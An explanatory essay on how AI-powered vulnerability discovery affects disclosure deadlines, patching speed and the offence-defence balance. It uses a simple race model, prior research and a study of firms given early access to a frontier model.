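| Anthropic, serious flaws reported from 2027 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

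For now, Project Zero keeps a flaw secret for longer than it used to if the software maker fixes it in ten days, and for less time if the maker takes 80 days. From 2028, a maker that still takes 80 days will leave its users exposed to a published flaw for 50 days.

Project Zero no longer waits after a patch to publish a flaw's details, on the assumption that attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Silvanovich thinks the wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. Her assumption about attackers' speed is deliberately pessimistic, since even Mythos Preview failed to build exploits from most of the Windows patches in Anthropic's June study. The published details could still help a less capable attacker. Anthropic has kept a 30-day wait after a patch.

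The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, sets deadlines for reporting flaws to government bodies, not to the public. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These duties don't apply to a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, so in most cases they don't affect the 90-day convention. Critics of the draft law objected that it would let more people know about unpatched flaws, and Madhavapeddy's experience makes a leak of even a brief description more worrying.

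### Whom each option protects

Shorter disclosure windows mostly protect people who use software, such as browsers, whose makers can write and deliver a fix within weeks, but they expose people who depend on projects that are slow to release fixes or on equipment that is hard to update. Anthropic will negotiate separate timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocol specifications. This avoids publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it, but users then rely on secrecy for longest where an attack could do the most harm.

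Software makers told Project Zero that if it suddenly cut its deadline, they might fix the flaws it reported before worse ones that had no deadline, or decide the new deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it. Project Zero therefore shortened its deadline in stages, whereas Anthropic is cutting its deadline for serious flaws by two-thirds in one step.

Setting shorter deadlines for more serious flaws puts the most pressure on maintainers where an attack would hurt users most. Project Zero refuses to do this because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. The curl project instead keeps only serious flaws private. Stenberg hopes that making minor flaws public will let outsiders help check the fixes before release, because people with AI tools now search each announced fix for mistakes and the nearby code for similar flaws. He admits that this gives attackers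 slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, and he sees no way to avoid it. His policy seems reasonable for a project this overloaded, as long as attackers can't combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

*Quiet fixes*, which repair a flaw without announcing it, used to hide the flaw from attackers who followed announcements but didn't read code. They offer much less protection when an AI agent can read every change to a program. They also give users no reason to install the fix quickly. According to Antipov's Russian article *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* (2026), the Linux kernel's developers have compromised by fixing AI-found flaws openly but leaving exploit details out of the note that accompanies the change. This denies attackers a ready-made method but still shows distributors that they need the fix.

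A report that includes a ready patch can shorten the time a flaw exists, which changing the publication date can't do directly. The patch helps even if an attacker has already found the flaw. Anthropic includes a proposed patch where it can, but maintainers still have to review and release it. Madhavapeddy called his fix for cohttp straightforward, but it would still normally have taken a week or two to reach users.

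## If both sides have the same AI, who gains?

Writing and installing fixes sooner helps only if attackers don't speed up by more. In February Anthropic assumed that defenders who moved quickly would have the advantage even though attackers would have the same ability, while Peter Dohr expected the two sides to cancel out. Researchers call how far a technology helps attackers compared with defenders the *offence-defence balance*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer that balance towards safety as an open question, since a tool that finds vulnerabilities is useful to both sides. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), thinks that what would move the balance towards defence matters more than which side is ahead. A small model helps identify what would move it.

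### A race for one flaw

Suppose there is one flaw that nobody has found. Attackers find it at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*. At a rate of 0.1, a side searching alone would take ten years on average to find it. After defenders find the flaw, it takes *L* years for users to install the fix, including triage, fix time and the patch gap.

Attackers miss their chance only if defenders find the flaw first and attackers then fail to find it during the delay. The chance that defenders are first is their share of the total search rate, d/(a+d). The chance that attackers then find nothing for *L* years is e^(−aL), which shrinks as they search faster or the delay grows. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the flaw never reaches attackers, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that it does:

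1 − (d/(a+d)) × e^(−aL)

The rates in this table are invented for illustration, so only the differences between the rows mean anything.

| Case | a | d | L | Chance that attackers find the flaw in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 months | 51% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 1 | 3 months | 61% |
| Both search ten times faster and fixes arrive ten times sooner | 1 | 1 | 9 days | 51% |
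| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.1 | 1 | 3 months | 11% |
| Both search ten times faster and overload doubles the delay | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 70% |

Dohr is right if everything speeds up together, including repairs. If only the searching speeds up, attackers gain, because they are more likely to find a flaw during the three months it takes to repair. This supports Anthropic's call for faster patching, but patching can do little by itself. When both sides search equally fast, attackers find half the flaws first, so even instant repair can't push their chance of finding a flaw before it is fixed below 50%. Faster repair helps more when defenders already search faster than attackers. If attackers find flaws at a rate of 1 per year and defenders search ten times as fast, cutting the repair delay from three months to nine days lowers the attackers' chance from 29% to 11%.

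The overload case may be less pessimistic than it looks, because delays can double with a much smaller increase in work. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, by Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), treats repairs as a queue. In such a queue, a team that can fix ten flaws a month and receives eight takes half a month on average to clear each one. If it receives nine, the average rises to a full month, and at ten the queue grows without limit. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) adds that triage gets worse as the backlog grows. Many open-source maintainers were already in this position by May.

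### What the simple model leaves out

A published patch raises *a* because attackers can read it. The model uses one rate for the whole delay, so it understates both the danger in the days after a release, when AI may need only hours to write an exploit, and the benefit of installing patches quickly. Lohn and Jackson reached a similar view in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), before language models could write exploits well. In the data they used, 78% of vulnerabilities already had a patch when they became public, but a typical patch took about 100 days to reach half the affected systems. They concluded that automatic exploit writing would help attackers more than automatic patch writing would help defenders, and that faster installation could matter more than either.

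Some flaws are also much easier to find than others. If each side would take three months on average to find a flaw, attackers have an 82% chance of finding it before it is patched when patching takes three months, and a 55% chance when patching takes nine days. If each side would take a century on average, the chance is about 50% either way. Fast patching therefore matters most for easy flaws, which are the ones weaker models can find.

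These percentages aren't chances of a break-in, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it. But one attacker's success can draw in others. Cosandal and colleagues mention a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, which is print-management software. An attacker with hundreds of AI agents was running code on a victim's machine in under four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

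In their model, each active attacker attracts more attackers until someone fixes the flaw. With their starting numbers, attackers exploit a flaw 34 times on average. When they double both the attackers' and the defenders' rates, the average becomes infinite. Each flaw is still attacked a finite number of times, but a few stay undiscovered by defenders for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no limit.

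This happens because attackers join at a rate of 0.4 and leave at a rate of 0.25, for a net growth of 0.15. When AI doubles only the joining rate, net growth rises to 0.55. Defenders' rate of discovery also doubles, but only from 0.25 to 0.5, so it falls behind. The result assumes that AI doesn't also make attackers leave sooner and that the supply of attackers is endless. In a second version, where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite. So the paper is good evidence that equal speed-ups need not cancel out, but it doesn't show that they won't in practice. It also has useful advice for a defender with a fixed budget, which is to keep discovery and repair moving at the same pace, since the slower one sets the limit.

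### A bad year before better ones

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment in the same proportion. They imagined a program with a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds a random selection of them. The attackers' zero-days are the flaws they have found and the defenders haven't.

In a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, attackers have 9 zero-days on average, because the two sides find mostly different flaws. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25. If each finds 90, attackers have 9 again, and if each finds all 100, they have none. More searching by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because an invader can walk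 to the gap.

The race to find a single flaw shows the same pattern when counted year by year. The next table shows the share of today's flaws that attackers would find before defenders. It leaves out new flaws and the time it takes to install patches.

| | Both sides search at 0.1 a year | Both sides search at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 9% | 43% |
| Second year | 7% | 6% |
| Third year | 6% | 1% |
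| All later years | 27% | Under 1% |

In both columns, attackers eventually find half the flaws first, but in the faster world they find most of that half within a year. AI could therefore cause a very bad year without changing the long-run balance. This fits Anthropic's position in May that AI would ultimately help developers catch bugs before release, but that there would be new risks in the interim, "while vulnerabilities are being rapidly discovered and slowly patched".

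Garfinkel and Dafoe did not predict how long the bad period would last, and thought the short-term effect of automation was ambiguous. Their later, safer stage also depends on defenders investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag in security, points out that if attackers invest and defenders don't, attackers gain. A software company may reach the safer stage years before a hospital that still runs the company's old products.

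### How often two people find the same flaw

Finding and fixing flaws helps defenders only if attackers would otherwise have found them. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers were unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw, so fixing it would hardly reduce the supply of flaws available to them.

Two studies from 2017 estimated rediscovery rates. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stockpile of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied bug reports for software such as browsers and Android, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. The estimates probably differ because people who stockpile exploits prefer flaws that others will miss, while many people look for bugs in browsers. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the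 RAND study the most sophisticated available, though not conclusive.

In the race model, these estimates correspond to search rates of roughly 0.06 to 0.2 a year, so the starting rate of 0.1 is realistic for that period. At those rates, someone else has only a 1% to 5% chance of finding the same flaw during a three-month delay, so keeping a flaw secret for 90 days was a reasonable tradeoff in 2017.

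There is no comparable estimate for AI. The Linux kernel's daily duplicate reports and Anthropic's growing number of independent discoveries suggest that rediscovery has become more common. But both mostly involve people who report what they find, and attackers may search different code or look for different types of flaws.

Using the same model doesn't guarantee the same findings either. Carlini's team found some flaws in only two of 20 attempts. At that success rate, a defender who runs the search 20 times has an 88% chance of finding the flaw, while an attacker who runs it once has a 10% chance. So a software maker that can afford many attempts on its own code has an advantage over a criminal who searches many targets once each, but not over an intelligence agency, which can afford just as many attempts.

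Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find favours defenders, because each fix is then more likely to remove a flaw that attackers have found or would soon find. They suspected that the overlap would be greater with automated tools than with people. But overlap also makes it more dangerous to delay a patch, since attackers may soon find the same flaw.

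### Whether the flaws run out

The safer stage arrives only if defenders can find most of the flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones. Lohn and Jackson had doubts about the first condition. They compared simple fuzzers with the crowds who take part in bug bounties. After a fuzzer has searched ten times as long, it finds new flaws at 1% of its earlier rate or less. The bounty hunters' rate falls only to about 40%, so they can keep finding flaws for many years. The number of flaws must be finite, but the bounty hunters showed no sign of having found them all.

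A language model seems closer to the bounty hunters, because it can try a different approach when one fails. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had, so Opus 4.6 had evidently missed most of them, and nobody knows how many Mythos Preview missed. Lohn and Jackson feared that very creative tools could be counterproductive, "continually flooding the market with vulnerabilities" that defenders must manage and attackers can use. For clearing vulnerabilities out of a program before its release, they preferred a fast tool that eventually stops finding new ones over a creative tool that keeps finding more.

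New code matters even more in the long run. If both sides search equally fast, attackers will find half of all new flaws first, and searching faster only means the flaws are found sooner. To do better, defenders have to write code with fewer flaws or find the flaws before attackers can see the code. Searching before release is defenders' clearest advantage, because attackers normally can't examine a product until it's out. It helps less with open-source projects developed in public, and not at all with products already in use, such as a scanner a hospital bought in 2015.

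Brockman is optimistic about new code. OpenAI has started training models to write "superhumanly secure code" and hopes to eliminate some classes of vulnerability from newly written software. He also expects AI to make *formal verification* practical. Proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires has been too laborious for people to do at scale. But a proof covers only the requirements in the specification. If the specification omits the rule that one customer must not see another's records, a program can pass verification and still show them.

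There is also evidence that AI is adding flaws. Brian Martin counted hundreds in the AI program OpenClaw, though that is a single product. But Android's experience with safer programming languages shows that a determined company can introduce fewer new flaws. Neither example is enough to predict what will happen across all software, where much of the new code will come from people who can't check what a model wrote.

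### Attackers usually need more than one flaw

The race model leaves out the layers of defence that can protect a well-defended organisation even after attackers find a flaw. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how far such layers could offset a huge increase in attacks. An attack succeeds only if every layer fails, so its chance of success is the layers' failure rates multiplied together. If an organisation has ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five independent attacks succeeds is only 0.1%. Keeping the chance that low against five million attacks would take about 17 more layers of the same quality.

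Lohn considers this a small increase, given that attacks have grown a millionfold, but it is not small for a clinic with two IT staff. He acknowledges that each defence can annoy users or slow their work. The layers also have to fail independently, but a stolen administrator's password might switch off several at once. A web service open to the internet may have only one or two layers.

His results also depend heavily on how often defenders notice an attack. In one example, 100,000 attackers learn from their mistakes, and each must get through 15 defences that take 20 attempts apiece. If defenders notice 5% of attempts, the chance that any attacker gets through undetected is under 5%. By the same formula, if they notice only 2.5%, at least one attacker almost certainly gets through undetected. Small improvements in logging and monitoring can therefore be worth as much as a large reduction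 in the number of attackers. This is a good argument for the parts of Anthropic's May advice that weren't about patching.

### What happened to the firms with early access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) has the best real data on what happens when defenders get a better model first. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied 13 organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview. They were the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, plus IBM, which joined in May. Mosk calls them all firms, though the Linux Foundation is a non-profit.

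To estimate the model's effect, Mosk compared the change in these firms' results with the change at firms that didn't have it. His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model throughout. He also used 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle and Intel, but only until May, because Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June without naming them. He drew on 176,384 CVEs published since January 2024 and two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

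| Result for the firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 other large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40%, on weaker evidence |
| Share exploited within one month | Down about two thirds, from 1.4% | No significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down about two thirds, from 1.9% |
| Number exploited | Too few cases for a reliable estimate | No significant change |

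The 120% increase amounts to about 36 extra disclosures per firm per month, on top of 29. Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage rose more, by about 150%. Disclosures increased both for the memory errors that AI finds most easily and for flaws that no crash can reveal, such as missing permission checks. The typical time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't simply publishing old reports.

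It is less certain how much of this was due to Mythos Preview, because Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's ordinary models either. After Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, when Opus 4.6 came out, the increase he could attribute to Mythos Preview fell to about 60%. That figure may be too low, since some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

After the launch, the firms' own security teams found about 32 vulnerabilities a month per firm, up from 4. That increase accounts for only about a third of the rise in disclosures. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, contributed more, rising from 18 to 54. The increase relative to other large firms is smaller partly because that comparison stops before disclosures peaked.

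### Did the firms fix flaws as quickly as before?

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. He tested this on flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to software makers, because those reports didn't depend on Mythos Preview. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also kept shipping fixes for these firms' flaws a median of one day after publication.

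These figures include only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, and Anthropic's two-week average has the same weakness. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but the increase in disclosures was only about 470 a month across all 13 firms. The rest could still be waiting to be fixed or disclosed, in which case the study doesn't count them. Microsoft's backlog of SharePoint flaws in May suggests that at least some were waiting.

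### What a falling share proves

The drop in the share of flaws that attackers exploited does not necessarily mean that defenders gained, because the share can also fall when firms disclose more flaws. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. With a better model, the firms disclose 3,000, including 2,000 that no attacker had noticed. If attackers still exploit 14, the share falls by two thirds to under 0.5%, even though the firms have prevented no attacks.

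Mosk's results look much like this, as he acknowledges. At the firms with access, the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large firms. The fall in the share came mainly from zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them. This would be expected if the firms had disclosed many more flaws found by scanning code, since defenders often learn of a zero-day only because somebody has used it in an attack. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", partly because only 13 firms had access.

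The study's good news is that attackers don't seem to have used the extra disclosed flaws in the first few months. Disclosing a flaw tells attackers about it, so doubling the disclosures could have led to many more attacks. Public exploit code for these firms' flaws did rise roughly in proportion to disclosures, relative to the other large firms, and a standard scoring system rated the extra flaws as no less likely to be exploited than earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets. If AI removes that limit, the result may not last.

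His data also can't rule out that early access prevented some attacks. They rule out a doubling of attacks on these 13 firms, but not a moderate rise or fall. The firms have only about four zero-days a month between them, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

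Other limits are harder to fix with more data. Anthropic chose the firms that got access, and they differ from the Chinese firms in size, products and disclosure rules. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its rules around the time of the launch and found none. Investigators also notice attacks on Chinese products much later, typically 175 days after a flaw becomes public, compared with the same day for the firms with access. In his main comparison, attackers had exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months. Most importantly, he has no data on whether users installed the fixes, so the study covers the security of the software firms offer, not the software people are running.

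### Who should get the best model first?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public to try to create the case in the race model where only defenders speed up. It wrote in May that Project Glasswing gave the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage". If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, so helping a few firms can protect billions of people. And no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

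Even a short head start can be valuable. Suppose both sides search at a rate of 1 a year, but attackers can't start for the first six months. If users get the fix three months after defenders find a given flaw, the head start lowers the attackers' chance of finding it before then from 61% to 39%. If the fix takes six months, the chance falls only from 70% to 50%. Slow repairs remove much of the benefit, so restricting a model makes most sense when the firms that have it can deliver their fixes before the restriction stops mattering.

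OpenAI objected in its cybersecurity action plan that limiting such systems to a very few approved partners "misses the central challenge", because criminals would adopt whatever tools they could get. It wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. The plan also called for safeguards and oversight, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Hadas Gold of CNN described OpenAI's decision to open its programme to all vetted levels of government as a sharp contrast with Anthropic.

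The contrast was smaller than it sounds, because both companies vetted their users. Anthropic had admitted roughly 200 organisations by June, and OpenAI had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. Admitting more users helps more of the defenders who need it, but it also gives criminals more accounts to steal and makes careful vetting harder. Neither company has published evidence on how often attackers have got in this way.

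OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, calls the defender's window "a narrowing opportunity" and predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months. OpenAI had released its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, but Brockman had explained that the window was narrowing because other companies had since published open-weight models just a few months behind. Restricting access can delay attackers by about that long, and no company can extend the delay alone.

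OpenAI offered $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed to have defenders use within six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers get priority, in response to the complaint that the best tools go to the richest firms. But the sum is largely a discount on OpenAI's own products, and a water company that learns of 300 flaws still needs someone to fix them. OpenAI reports that water utilities used earlier help to review their systems and develop patches without interrupting the supply, but it doesn't say how many flaws they fixed.

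The complaint is only partly fair to Anthropic. A hospital can't repair Windows, so it gains more when Microsoft has the model than when the hospital does. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch, and later offered qualifying customers its scanning tools for use with its public models. But Microsoft's discoveries leave the hospital with a thousand patches a month to install, and attackers can study each one. If the hospital can't keep up, Microsoft's early access may leave it worse off for a while. The hospital would benefit most from help installing updates and isolating old machines, which neither company's model provides by itself.

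Some of the benefit spread to firms without access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who earn money or credit by reporting flaws. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They seem to have moved to products where they didn't have to compete with Mythos Preview. The effect was small for each person, about one fewer flaw every two years in the 13 firms' code. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

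Excluding Chinese firms also puts people outside China at risk. Many of the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are in routers and cameras from companies such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. Attackers combine the infected devices into large networks, which they can use to attack people who have never bought a Chinese router. Outside researchers can still search such products for flaws with publicly available models. Mosk found that some researchers who had stopped examining the 13 firms' code reported more flaws in Chinese products, though that estimate is based on very few people.
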